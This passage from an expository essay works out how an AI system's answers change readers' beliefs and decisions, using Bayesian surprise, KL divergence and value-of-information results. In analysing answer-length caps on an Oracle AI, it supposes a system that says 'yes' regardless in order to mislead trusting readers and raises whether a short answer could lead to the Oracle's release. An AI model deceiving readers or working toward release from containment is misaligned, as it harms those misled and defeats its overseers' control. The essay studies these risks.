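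The gap widens as the hypothesis becomes less likely. Suppose a reader thinks the dam above her town has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this week. She asks an AI system that can only say "yes" or "no", and she trusts it completely. A "yes" takes her from one in a million to certainty, so its Bayesian surprise is log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A "no" scores 0.0000014 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two answers give an expected Bayesian surprise of about 0.00002 bits. The one-bit cap is more than 40,000 times this expected value, but a "yes" scores about 20 times the cap.

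Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, who study how much computer systems reveal about secrets, have faced the same problem. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information suits Shannon's problem, in which people use a channel many times, but not the case of an attacker who sees only one output. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) distinguish a static view of leakage from a dynamic one. The static view covers all possible outputs and helps decide whether to run a system. The dynamic view covers only the output that occurred and helps decide whether to stop a run in progress.

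One of their examples is a program that prints either "a" or "b". The observer gives one possible secret a probability of 7/8 and two others 1/16 each. The program prints "b", which rules out the first secret and leaves the others at 1/2 each. Both are now eight times as likely as before, so the Bayesian surprise is 3 bits, even though the output has only two possible values. The average surprise over both outputs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.54 bits.

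A defender of the cap can reply that it does limit single answers, because having fewer possible answers lowers the maximum chance of a very large change. As the first section explained, an answer's Bayesian surprise cannot exceed its surprisal. A reader must therefore have given any answer that changes her beliefs by 20 bits a probability of at most one in 2^20, or about one in a million. If there are only two possible answers, only one of them can be that unlikely, so the chance of a 20-bit change is also at most one in 2^20. With 1,024 possible answers, 1,023 of them could each have that probability, so the chance of a 20-bit change could be almost one in 1,024.

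### An AI that says "yes" regardless

All these probabilities are the reader's own. Suppose the AI system says "yes" to the question about the dam whether or not the dam is going to fail, and the reader still trusts it completely. She expects a "yes" once in a million times, but the system says it every time. Every reader who asks and trusts the system this way goes from a one-in-a-million belief that the dam will fail to certainty. The actual average change in belief is then 20 bits per answer, although each reader expected 0.00002 bits and no answer was longer than one binary digit.

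The one-bit bound can fail even with a better system than this. If the system correctly says "yes" before every failure but also gives a false "yes" 1% of the time, the actual average for trusting readers is 0.2 bits, over 9,000 times what they expected. That is still below one bit, but the average rises with the rate of false alarms and passes one bit at about 5%.

The readers in this example follow Bayes' rule correctly, but they are wrong about how often the system answers "yes" when the dam is sound. A reader who knew that this happened 1% of the time would raise her probability of a dam failure only from one in a million to about one in 10,000, a Bayesian surprise of 0.0005 bits. To reach even 50%, she would have to believe that false alarms were as rare as dam failures.

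The mathematical results avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows how the system works. Soares and colleagues give their attacker access to the system's implementation details. In Holland and colleagues' proof, the verifier's beliefs are exact Bayesian posteriors, so they take the debater's actual strategy into account. Assuming an informed observer is a sensible precaution in computer security, because an attacker who understands the system can learn the most about its secrets. But when an AI system might mislead its readers, those who understand it least may be most at risk.

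Experience gives some protection. A reader who got a "yes" to several unrelated one-in-a-million questions would start to doubt the system, if she had left any room for doubt. But if a million people each ask one question, none of them sees enough answers to notice.

### What a cap can still limit

Length is also a poor guide to which of two answers has more effect. Suppose the homeowner asks why old floor tiles can contain asbestos, and the system sends 500 words that repeat a leaflet she already knows and believes. At eight binary digits per character, that is roughly 24,000 digits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero. The "yes" about the dam is one digit and scores 20 bits. Compressing the text wouldn't fix this, because some of the remaining digits would encode the choice of wording, which gives her no information about her tiles.

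The defender can accept this, because a safety limit only has to keep the effect below some level, not rank the answers under it. A bridge's weight limit is useful even though it doesn't show which lorry carries the most valuable load. This is a good reply to the objection about ranking, but it doesn't address the AI system that always says "yes". The cap fails as a limit there too, because it applies to the average effect the reader expects, and the system's actual behaviour can be quite different.

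Capping the number of bits in an answer still limits how many outcomes a system can choose between, though not how extreme any of them is. A given reader who asks a given question will respond to each possible answer in a particular way, so a system with two possible answers can produce at most two different sets of beliefs in her, even if it lies and she trusts it completely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal relies on this weaker guarantee. They don't need to know how often the Oracle will give each answer, because they want every answer on the list to be safe for the Oracle to give. Someone therefore has to consider what would happen if people believed each answer and it was false. Checking two answers is easy, but checking 1,024 is laborious, and 20 binary digits allow over a million.

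The check also has to include the question, because a short answer gets most of its meaning from the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a "yes" or a "no" would lead to an Oracle's release. That is plausible for a question about floor tiles, but much less so for a question about whether it would be safe to connect the Oracle to the internet.

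## The case for counting only changed decisions

The homeowner asks about her tiles because she has to decide whether to remove them herself or hire a specialist contractor. If she would hire the contractor whatever the AI system told her, there is a good argument that its answer had no impact, even if it changed her beliefs a great deal. On this view, information matters only if it changes what someone does.

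Economists and statisticians measure this effect by the *value of information*, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing with the information than without it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a paper on the value of perception and communication in decision making, traces formal study of the idea at least as far back as David Blackwell and lists Ronald Howard's 1966 work among later developments.

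Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any result that the other allows. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, this holds exactly when adding random noise to the more informative experiment can imitate the less informative one.

This test can't rank every pair of experiments. Suppose one AI system answers "asbestos" for every tile that contains it and for half of those that don't. A second system answers "asbestos" for half of the tiles that contain it and for none of the others. A homeowner with a prior of 50% can expect 0.31 bits of Bayesian surprise from either system. If she would do the work herself only when the probability of asbestos was below 20%, the second system is useless to her, because its answers change her probability to 100% or 33% and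 she hires the contractor either way. The first system changes it to 67% or 0%, so it is useless to a homeowner who would hire the contractor only above 80%. The two systems have the same expected information gain, although each of these homeowners has a use for only one of them.

An analyst could also measure how far an answer changes the probabilities of the reader's possible actions, ignoring what she gains or loses from them. Baldi suggested measuring relevance this way. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) develops a related measure of what messages change in a decision maker (a person, another organism or a machine), but defines it using the decision maker's beliefs about the world.

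### A reader with two options

Suppose the contractor costs £1,000, and the homeowner would pay £2,000 to avoid the harm of disturbing asbestos herself. Hiring the contractor is better if the probability of asbestos times £2,000 is more than £1,000, so her *decision threshold*, the probability at which her best action switches, is 50%. If she would pay £20,000 to avoid the harm, the threshold would be 5%.

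Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a simple formula for the value of news in a decision of this kind. If the news moves the reader from a prior q to a posterior p, and her threshold is r, then:

value of the news = |p − r| if r lies between q and p, and zero otherwise

The unit is the amount at stake, here £2,000. (If the prior is exactly on the threshold, the value depends on how she breaks the tie.)

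In their example the threshold is 0.5. Moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, although the Bayesian surprises are similar, at 0.55 and 0.51 bits. The homeowner who starts at 49% would have removed the tiles herself. At 90%, she expects hiring the contractor for £1,000 to prevent £1,800 of harm, so the answer is worth £800 to her, or 0.4 times £2,000. The homeowner who starts at 51% would have hired the contractor anyway.

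Frankel and Kamenica interpret the £800 as the most she could have paid for the news without regretting it. Like Bayesian surprise, this measure relies on her new beliefs, which may be wrong. If the tiles turn out to be free of asbestos, the answer has made her waste £1,000, but its value under the formula is still £800.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead values an AI system's signal by how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if she used it optimally. This value can't be negative, because she could always ignore the signal. The paper notes that people may gain less in practice, for example because they misinterpret the signal.

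Decisions with more than two options can have several thresholds. In another of Frankel and Kamenica's examples, a person chooses between three actions without knowing whether the state is X or Y. The first action is worth 1 in X and 0 in Y, the second is worth 1/3 in X and 3/4 in Y, and the third is worth 0 in X and 1 in Y. As the probability of Y rises, the best choice switches from the first action to the second at 8/17 (about 47%) and from the second to the third at 4/7 (about 57%).

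This is equivalent to two separate two-action decisions with those thresholds, weighted by 17/12 and 7/12. If the probability of Y rises from 40% to 90%, the first decision contributes 0.61 and the second 0.19, for a total of 0.8. The direct calculation also gives 0.8, because at 90% the third action has an expected payoff of 0.9 and the first has an expected payoff of 0.1.

### Which measures match a decision?

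So far the value of information and Bayesian surprise look like rivals. Frankel and Kamenica show that they are more closely related. They call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero if the news doesn't change beliefs.
- The average total for two pieces of news doesn't depend on which one the reader sees first.

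The last condition is the hardest to check by eye. Suppose a homeowner with a prior of 50% consults an AI system that is right nine times in ten and sends a tile to a laboratory that is always right. If she asks the AI first, its answer moves her belief by 40 points, to 90% or 10%. The laboratory result then has a 90% chance of moving it another 10 points in the same direction and a 10% chance of moving it 90 points back, an average of 18 points. If she gets the laboratory result first, it moves her belief by 50 points and the AI's answer adds nothing.

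| Measure | AI first, then laboratory | Laboratory first, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 40 + 18 = 58 points | 50 + 0 = 50 points |
| Squared belief shift | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.53 + 0.47 = 1 bit | 1 + 0 = 1 bit |
| Value with a threshold of 30% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

Belief shift therefore fails the test, which means it does not equal the value of news in any decision problem. Squared distance and KL divergence both pass the test.

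The condition on order applies only to averages, so Bayesian surprise can meet it even though it doesn't add up across individual answers. Frankel and Kamenica point out that requiring order not to matter for every pair of messages would be too strict. Only a measure that scored everything zero could meet that requirement along with the other two conditions.

Frankel and Kamenica use the term *cost of uncertainty* for what the reader loses, on average, by not knowing the state. For a homeowner at 50% with a threshold of 50%, it is £500, because either option has a 50% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs her £1,000. They show that the average value of any news equals the average fall in this cost. The average total for two pieces of news therefore depends only on her uncertainty before the first and after the second. The order of the news affects neither, which is why a valid measure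 has to meet the condition on averages.

For the converse, they construct a decision problem to fit any measure that meets the conditions. The reader reports a probability for each state, and her payment depends on the report and the true state so that reporting honestly maximizes her expected payment. The measure is the KL divergence when she is paid the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state. If she is 90% sure of one of two states, she expects to earn 0.53 more by reporting 90% than by reporting 50%, using base 2 logarithms.

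The result can also be shown on a graph of the reader's loss from uncertainty against her probability. The value of the news is the vertical gap, at her posterior, between this curve and its tangent at her prior. This gap is called a *Bregman divergence*, and if the curve is entropy, it equals the KL divergence. For a homeowner who goes from 90% to 50%, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the tangent at 90% reaches 1.74 bits at 50%, which leaves a gap of 0.74 bits. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) proves a similar link between Bregman divergences and decisions for use in pricing data.

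No metric is valid. A metric is a distance in the strict sense, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But a valid measure must give the same average total whether the reader sees two pieces of news in sequence or both at once. A metric could meet this requirement only if detours never added any distance. The route from 50% to 90% and then to 0% would have to be exactly as long as the direct route from 50% to 0%, even though it first moves away from 0%. The KL divergence isn't a metric, but this isn't a defect, because no metric could equal the value of news in any decision.

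Frankel and Kamenica's results also help settle which distribution should come first in the divergence. They show that, for a smooth measure that is zero when beliefs don't change, the order in which news arrives is irrelevant on average only if the second derivative with respect to the posterior doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose there are two states, and one of them has prior probability q and posterior probability p. With the posterior first, the second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which meets the condition. With the prior first, it is q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², which depends on q and so doesn't meet it. The prior-first version of Bayesian surprise is therefore not the value of news in any decision.

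### Adding up every two-action decision

An analyst who measures the impact of an AI system's answer rarely knows what the reader has to decide. The analyst can instead add up the answer's value over every probability threshold at which the reader's decision might change. When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the tiles contain asbestos, the KL divergence is a weighted sum of these values.

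Suppose the answer raises the reader's probability from q to p. It changes her action only for thresholds r between q and p, and for each of those it is worth p − r. Give each threshold a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)) and add them up:

∫ from q to p of (p − r) / (r(1 − r)) dr

The fraction splits into two simpler ones, because p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r = p − r:

(p − r) / (r(1 − r)) = p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)

The integral of p/r from q to p is p × ln(p/q). The second term, with its minus sign, integrates to (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The total is therefore:

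p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence between posterior and prior, in nats. If the answer lowers the probability instead, the value at each threshold is r − p, and the integral, now from p to q, gives the same formula.

The table breaks down the sum for the homeowner who went from 50% to 90%.

| Range of thresholds | Value of the answer at the midpoint | Weight at the midpoint | Contribution of the range |
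|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.35 | 4.0 | 0.1418 nats |
| 60% to 70% | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.1100 nats |
| 70% to 80% | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.0796 nats |
| 80% to 90% | 0.05 | 7.8 | 0.0367 nats |
| Total | | | 0.3681 nats |

Dividing by ln 2 gives her Bayesian surprise, 0.53 bits. Thresholds below 50% or above 90% contribute nothing because at those thresholds the answer wouldn't change her action.

Adding the values makes sense for a reader with several separate decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) supports this interpretation by showing that if information is worth more in one decision problem than in another, the first problem is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added.

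The choice of weights is harder to defend. If every threshold has the same weight, the sum is half the squared belief shift instead. By that measure, a move from 10% to 50% counts the same as a move from 50% to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits for the first move and 0.53 bits for the second because it weights thresholds unequally. The weight is 4 for a threshold of 50%, 11 for 10% and about 100 for 1%. The first move brings its largest gains in decisions with thresholds just above 10%, which have higher weights than the thresholds just above 50% where the second move brings its largest gains.

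The difference is much greater for rare events. In the dam example, a single "yes" raised the reader's belief that the dam would fail from one in a million to certainty. The answer is worth 1 − r at each threshold r, and contributes 1/r after weighting, so every tenfold range of thresholds contributes the same 3.3 bits. Thresholds between one in a million and one in 100,000 count as much as those between 10% and 100%, and half of the 20 bits comes from thresholds below one in a thousand.

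Some decisions do have thresholds that low. If a night in a hotel costs her £100 and she values her safety at £10 million, she should leave when the probability of failure reaches one in 100,000. The KL divergence is a reasonable choice for an analyst concerned with cheap precautions against disasters. For ordinary purchases and repairs, where thresholds are rarely so extreme, equal weights may be more accurate. Frankel and Kamenica consider squared distance in one sense more natural for testing whether people update rationally, because it doesn't favour changes that cross particular probabilities.

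The KL weights also add up to infinity over the full range from 0 to 1, so the divergence is a weighted total, and an analyst can't read it as the average value of an answer to a reader whose threshold is drawn at random. Equal weights allow that reading. The derivation also covers only questions with two possible states, although the KL divergence remains valid when there are more.

### A gambler whose value is the KL divergence

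Betting is one decision problem in which the value of news equals the KL divergence. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that gives him the results of baseball games before they are widely known. The two teams are evenly matched, so he can bet at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, he should bet all his money each time, doubling it with every bet.

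Suppose the wire is wrong one time in ten. Betting everything would still maximise his expected capital, but he would lose it all the first time the wire was wrong. Kelly assumes that the gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of his capital, and shows that he should then divide his money between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. With 90% on one team and 10% on the other, he multiplies his capital by 1.8 when the wire is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. (Betting 80% on the favoured team and keeping the rest has the same effect.) If he wins nine bets out of ten, £100 grows to about £3,970. In doublings per bet, his growth rate is:

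0.9 × log2(1.8) + 0.1 × log2(0.2) = 0.53

These are the same two terms as in the KL divergence for the homeowner who goes from 50% to 90%. The growth rate, averaged over the possible messages, equals the mutual information between message and result. Kelly wanted to show that mutual information had a practical meaning even when nobody was designing a code.

The result holds even when the odds aren't fair, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler should then ignore the posted odds and divide his money in proportion to his own probabilities. The odds change his capital's growth rate by the same amount with or without the news, so they cancel out of the difference between the two rates. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas are more complicated and less directly linked to information.

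Cabrales (2013) found a similar connection for people who buy information. An index of how attractive the purchase is depends on the relative entropy (KL divergence) from priors to posteriors.

Kelly's gambler benefits from every change in belief because he can adjust his stakes by any amount and reinvest his winnings. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and who can't reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even odds, news that raises his confidence in a team from 60% to 90% is then worth nothing, because he would have placed the same bet anyway. Most readers of an AI system's answers are closer to this position because they face all-or-nothing choices, like the homeowner who must either hire a contractor or not.

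### Decisions the reader hasn't made yet

An answer that doesn't change the reader's decision now can still affect what she does later. The homeowner who went from 51% to 90% was already going to hire the contractor. Suppose another AI system, which is right 80% of the time, then tells her that the tiles probably don't contain asbestos. Had she still been at 51%, she would drop to 21% and remove the tiles herself. From 90% she drops only to 69% and still hires the contractor. The first answer had no value by the two-action formula, but it determined how she responded to the second. Frankel and Kamenica acknowledge that their value applies to a piece of information in isolation, and that other information can add to it or make it redundant.

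An answer can also stop the reader from looking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who receive AI advice and then choose what else to find out, at a cost, before they act. It examines when the advice improves the quality of the final decision and when it reduces it, leaving out what the person spent on further information.

The homeowner's case shows how a reliable system could do harm by this standard. Suppose a perfectly accurate laboratory test costs £150. At 50%, deciding without the test would cost her £500 on average, so she pays for it and always makes the right choice. If the AI system first moves her belief to 90% or 10%, deciding without the test costs her only £100 on average, so she skips it and makes the wrong choice one time in ten. She is £50 better off on average, because she saves £150 on the test and loses £100 through mistakes. But her decisions are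 worse than they would have been without the AI, and so are the consequences for anyone else who breathes the dust.

The decision view has a practical advantage over measuring beliefs because researchers can observe what people do. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much decision-relevant information AI predictions and human decisions contain. In one experiment, the AI's predictions offered about 65% of the total possible gain over having no information, and people's own decisions offered about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still captured only 30%. To calculate such figures, researchers must define the task and its payoffs in advance. Open-ended questions to a chatbot usually have no agreed list of actions the reader might take.

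### Small changes in belief

When a reader has a fixed set of options, most small changes in her beliefs are worth nothing to her. Each option is best over a whole region of beliefs, so if she starts inside a region, news that barely changes her beliefs won't change her choice (Whitmeyer 2024, *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*). The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can therefore have no value, even if a larger amount would be useful.

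Whitmeyer shows that the value of a small amount of information depends on how the information is selected. He fixes the amount, measured by the average divergence between posterior and prior, and compares the most and least useful ways of providing it. Even a very small amount has some value when provided in the most useful way, but a small enough amount is almost always worthless when provided in the least useful way.

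Suppose the homeowner's prior is 30% and her threshold is 50%. One AI system has a 5% chance of finding strong evidence of asbestos, which would raise her probability to 90%. Otherwise, it lowers her probability to 27%. A second system moves her to either 43% or 17%, with equal probability. Her expected Bayesian surprise is 0.06 bits in both cases. The first system is worth £40 to her on average, because it has a 5% chance of giving her information worth £800. The second is worth nothing, because she removes the tiles herself whichever answer she gets. An AI system could therefore appear informative without being useful by choosing its answers in the second way, and it would score just as well on Bayesian surprise.

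But a tiny change in belief can also change an action. If an answer moves the homeowner from 49% to 51%, its Bayesian surprise is 0.001 bits, and she now hires the contractor. By Frankel and Kamenica's formula, the answer is worth 0.01 to her, or £20. The value is small because at 51% she is almost indifferent between the two options. It would be just as small if the answer had moved her from 1% to 51%, a Bayesian surprise of 2.4 bits.

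Other people may not be indifferent. The contractor gains £1,000 of work. Or suppose the reader is a councillor with the casting vote on whether to close a school because its tiles might contain asbestos. She may think the arguments for and against are almost equally strong, so news that moves her from 49% to 51% is worth very little to her. But she then votes to close the school, and hundreds of families have to make other arrangements. The value of information is calculated from her view of the stakes, so it omits any affected people she hasn't taken into account.

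Small changes in belief can also have a large total effect when many people read the same answer. Suppose a million readers have priors spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each with a decision threshold of 50%, and an AI system raises every reader's probability by two percentage points, capped at 100%. About 20,000 of them cross the threshold and change what they do. The Bayesian surprise for each of those readers is about 0.001 bits, and the answer is worth at most 2% of what was at stake to any of them. To detect this effect, an analyst would have to count the changed actions and work out their consequences for everyone, because the change in belief and the value to each reader are both close to zero.

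## When the reader's prior beliefs are unknown

Calculating an answer's Bayesian surprise requires the reader's prior, which the operator of an AI system rarely has. For example, a homeowner who asks whether her tiles contain asbestos seldom says how likely she already thinks it is.

Suppose three homeowners each read "probably asbestos" from the system that is right nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is nine for all three.

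| Prior | Posterior | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 85% | 98.1% | 0.15 bits |

The highest score for this answer is 0.82 bits, for a reader whose prior is about 18%. The score falls towards zero as the prior approaches 0% or 100%. An analyst who knows only the likelihood ratio can therefore say that the score is between 0 and 0.82 bits.

Small errors in the prior change the score most when the reader thinks the state is unlikely. If the analyst records 5% for the homeowner who starts at 2%, the calculated score is 0.53 bits instead of 0.28. Recording 47% for the homeowner who starts at 50% is also a three-point error, but it only changes the score from 0.53 to 0.57 bits.

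Some comparisons don't require knowing the prior. If two answers to the same question push the same reader in the same direction, the one with the stronger likelihood ratio always has the higher Bayesian surprise. If they push in opposite directions, the ranking can depend on the prior. For example, "probably asbestos" scores higher than "probably not asbestos" for a homeowner who thinks asbestos is 10% likely, but lower for one who thinks it is 90% likely.

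An analyst could also report the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm here is 3.17 bits for all three homeowners. But this measures only how strong the evidence is. It would still be 3.17 bits for someone who was already 99.9% sure and learned almost nothing. The analyst would also still need to know something about the reader, because the ratio a reader applies depends on how accurate she thinks the system is.

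### Averages over many readers

Suppose an AI system tells the residents of a town that the mayor has declared the school's floor tiles safe. Every resident starts with a 50% belief that the tiles are safe. Half of them trust the mayor and think he is nine times as likely to say this if the tiles are safe than if they aren't, so they move to 90%. The other half think he mostly says such things when he has something to hide, so they move to 10%. The average belief stays at 50%, but each resident's Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits.

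An accurate system can produce the same pattern. Suppose a thousand homeowners each believe there is a 50% chance that their own tiles contain asbestos, and half the tiles do. After asking the system, about 500 homeowners move to 90% and about 500 to 10%, so the average again stays at 50%.

The KL divergence between a group's average beliefs before and after can't exceed the average of its members' individual divergences. Polls that compare a population's average belief at two dates therefore give only a lower limit on how much its members changed their minds on average.

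Real readers move both towards and away from an AI's position. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI system's response. People moved towards the AI's position in 58.7% of cases, including 21.0% in which they switched sides. They didn't move in 22.1% of cases and moved away in 19.3%. Some of the movement away came from misreading the AI's position. When the researchers instead measured movement against the position each participant thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12.2%.

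### Zero priors and new hypotheses

A reader who follows Bayes' rule can't have an infinite Bayesian surprise, but the probabilities she reports can still produce one. Suppose a homeowner sets a slider for asbestos to 0% before reading an answer and to 30% afterward. One term in the sum for her surprise is then 0.3 × log2(0.3 / 0), which is infinite. Her result alone would make the average over a thousand readers infinite.

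The reader who entered 0% may have meant 0.4% and had no way to enter it. The analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on which number is used. The score is 1.4 bits with 0.5%, 2.1 bits with 0.1% and 3.1 bits with 0.01%.

An answer is harder to score when it raises a hypothesis the reader has never considered. Suppose the AI system tells the homeowner that the black adhesive under her tiles may contain asbestos, and she had never thought about the adhesive. She had no probability for this, not even zero, so the divergence is undefined. The analyst could assume she had reserved some probability for hazards she hadn't thought of. If the answer makes her 60% sure there is such a hazard, the score is 1.7 bits if she had reserved 5% and 3.0 bits if she had reserved 1%. But people don't normally have such a figure in mind, so the analyst would be inventing it.

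The analyst also can't ask the reader for her prior beforehand. The question "How likely is it that your adhesive contains asbestos?" gives her the idea, so her reply is no longer the prior she would have had. A measure that relies on asking may therefore leave out some of the most important answers, since telling people about a possibility they hadn't considered can affect them more than adjusting a probability they already had.

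### How finely to divide the states

Bayesian surprise also depends on which question the analyst uses to define the states. "Probably asbestos" scores 0.53 bits on whether the homeowner's tiles contain asbestos and nothing on whether her wiring is safe. When one set of states is a finer version of another, there is a simple relationship between the scores:

fine divergence = coarse divergence + sum over groups of posterior(group) × divergence within the group

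In the first section, an answer that raised the homeowner's probability of asbestos and pointed to the brown kind scored 1.61 bits. The change in her belief that there was asbestos of either kind accounts for 0.53 bits. Given that there was asbestos, her probability that it was white fell from 80% to 20% and her probability that it was brown rose from 20% to 80%, a divergence of 1.2 bits. Multiplying this by her 90% posterior for asbestos gives the remaining 1.08 bits.

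Merging states never increases the score, because the divergence within each merged group can't be negative. A score based on a few broad states is therefore a lower limit on the reader's total change in belief. The score has no natural upper limit, because the analyst can always divide the states further. Two scores are comparable only if the analyst used the same states for both.

### Asking readers for a probability

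The most direct way to obtain a prior is to ask the reader for it on a scale from 0 to 100. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993) gives some support for this, as it found that people assessed probabilities reliably with all three methods it tested. However, their estimates fell slightly during the experiment as they became less overconfident. A before-and-after study could mistake this kind of drift for the effect of an answer.

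*Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared the 0–100 probability scale with two seven-point rating scales. It found that the rating scales were just as reliable and that the probability scale added significant error. But a seven-point scale is too coarse for calculating Bayesian surprise. Homeowners at 2% and 10% would probably tick the same box, although the answer with a likelihood ratio of nine scores 0.28 bits for the first and 0.74 bits for the second.

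Random error is a bigger problem for Bayesian surprise than for belief shift. Suppose a reader's belief stays at 50%, but she reports 40% the first time and 60% the second. Her Bayesian surprise appears to be 0.12 bits. If another reader makes the opposite error, the two belief shifts cancel out, but the Bayesian surprises don't because the divergence is never negative. Random error therefore gives a group of readers a positive average Bayesian surprise even if none of their beliefs changed.

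The design of the rating scale also affects the results. Wu and colleagues didn't let participants choose 50%, because they wanted people to take a position. Someone who is undecided has to pick 49% or 51%, and moving from one to the other after reading the answer counts as switching sides. The researchers also left the first rating visible on the slider while participants gave the second. This probably reduces random error, but it may also encourage people to stick to their first rating.

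### Paying for honest reports

Economists often pay participants for accurate beliefs using a *proper scoring rule*, which, like the payment scheme in the previous section, makes honest reports earn the most on average. One popular version, the binarized scoring rule, offers a fixed prize, and the report determines the chance of winning it. Someone who reports probability q for a state wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the state is true and 1 − q² if it isn't.

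Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule with beliefs they already knew. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, such as eight in ten, and asked them to report the chance that it was red. When the experimenters showed the students exactly how reports affected their chances of winning an $8 prize, 41.5% of the reports were wrong. When the experimenters gave no figures and said only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong.

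With the full information, the wrong reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points and tended towards 50%. The payments make it tempting to report a number closer to 50%. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning if she reports it honestly. Reporting 70% lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and raises her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data and doesn't test new participants.

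This bias distorts Bayesian surprise most when readers hold confident beliefs. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance of asbestos but reports 11% also lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point. But an answer with a likelihood ratio of nine scores 0.76 bits when calculated from her report, compared with 0.15 bits from her actual belief.

Scoring rules also assume that the person has no stake in which state is true, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains. That is reasonable for urns, but the homeowner would have to pay a contractor if her tiles contained asbestos, so the prize might be worth twice as much to her in that case. If it is, and she believes the probability of asbestos is 50%, the binarized rule gives her a reason to report 67%, because the higher report makes her more likely to win the prize if she has to pay the contractor.

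If a study also observes what readers do, paying them to report their beliefs accurately can change their actions. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, consider someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then reports how likely her answer is to be right. If the payment for an accurate report is large enough, she could choose an option she knows is wrong so that she can correctly report that it is wrong. They examine which questions about beliefs researchers can pay people to answer accurately without giving them a reason to change their decisions.

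Payment by scoring rule also requires someone to find out the truth. A laboratory can test a tile, but nobody can collect a payment after a global catastrophe, and many questions will not have an answer for decades. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for honest reports when nobody can check them. It finds only sparse and weak evidence that they work, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to understand.

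Simpler schemes pay people for matching others' reports. In one study that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts, and those who could earn more by predicting a skilled group's forecasts were more accurate than those who were simply asked for a forecast. This helps with forecasting but can make the schemes unsuitable for measuring a prior. Bayesian surprise requires the reader's own belief, including any mistakes, but these schemes reward her for reporting what she thinks other people believe.

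### Using a population instead of a person

An analyst who can't question each reader could use survey data about similar people, but would need the full distribution of priors, not just the average. Suppose half of a population puts the chance of asbestos at 2% and the other half at 98%. An answer with a likelihood ratio of nine in favor of asbestos scores 0.53 bits if the analyst uses the average prior of 50%. The true scores are 0.28 bits for the first half and 0.02 for the second, an average of 0.15. Even the full distribution gives only the average effect on the group and doesn't show which readers changed their minds.

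Surveys also don't exist for most of the questions people ask an AI system, so some researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) distinguishes describing a group from predicting a person. It found that models describe groups quite well when researchers ask directly for the distribution of answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the difference from the human distribution was 0.011 to 0.023 with this method and 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave one answer at a time, on a scale where zero means identical. At predicting individuals, though, the models did no better than simple statistical methods and usually did worse.

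Other studies mostly agree that simulated people resemble one another too closely:

- *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that simulated answers were heavily concentrated on a few options. Prompting a model to generate several points of view first made them more diverse.
- In *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models reproduced which combinations of brand and promotion people preferred, with correlations above 0.85, but they lost much of the variation between people.
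- *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 responses to each scenario and found that the answers of models trained to follow instructions varied less than those of humans. Base models, which lack this training, varied more but often gave invalid answers.

According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), studies consistently find that LLM-simulated survey responses vary too little. If simulated readers cluster around 50%, an analyst will miss the people at 2% and 98%, whose beliefs an answer would change much less.

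Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested both priors and changes in belief. They gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each model rated political statements from 0 to 4, as the real person had done, then saw other participants' ratings and could revise its own.

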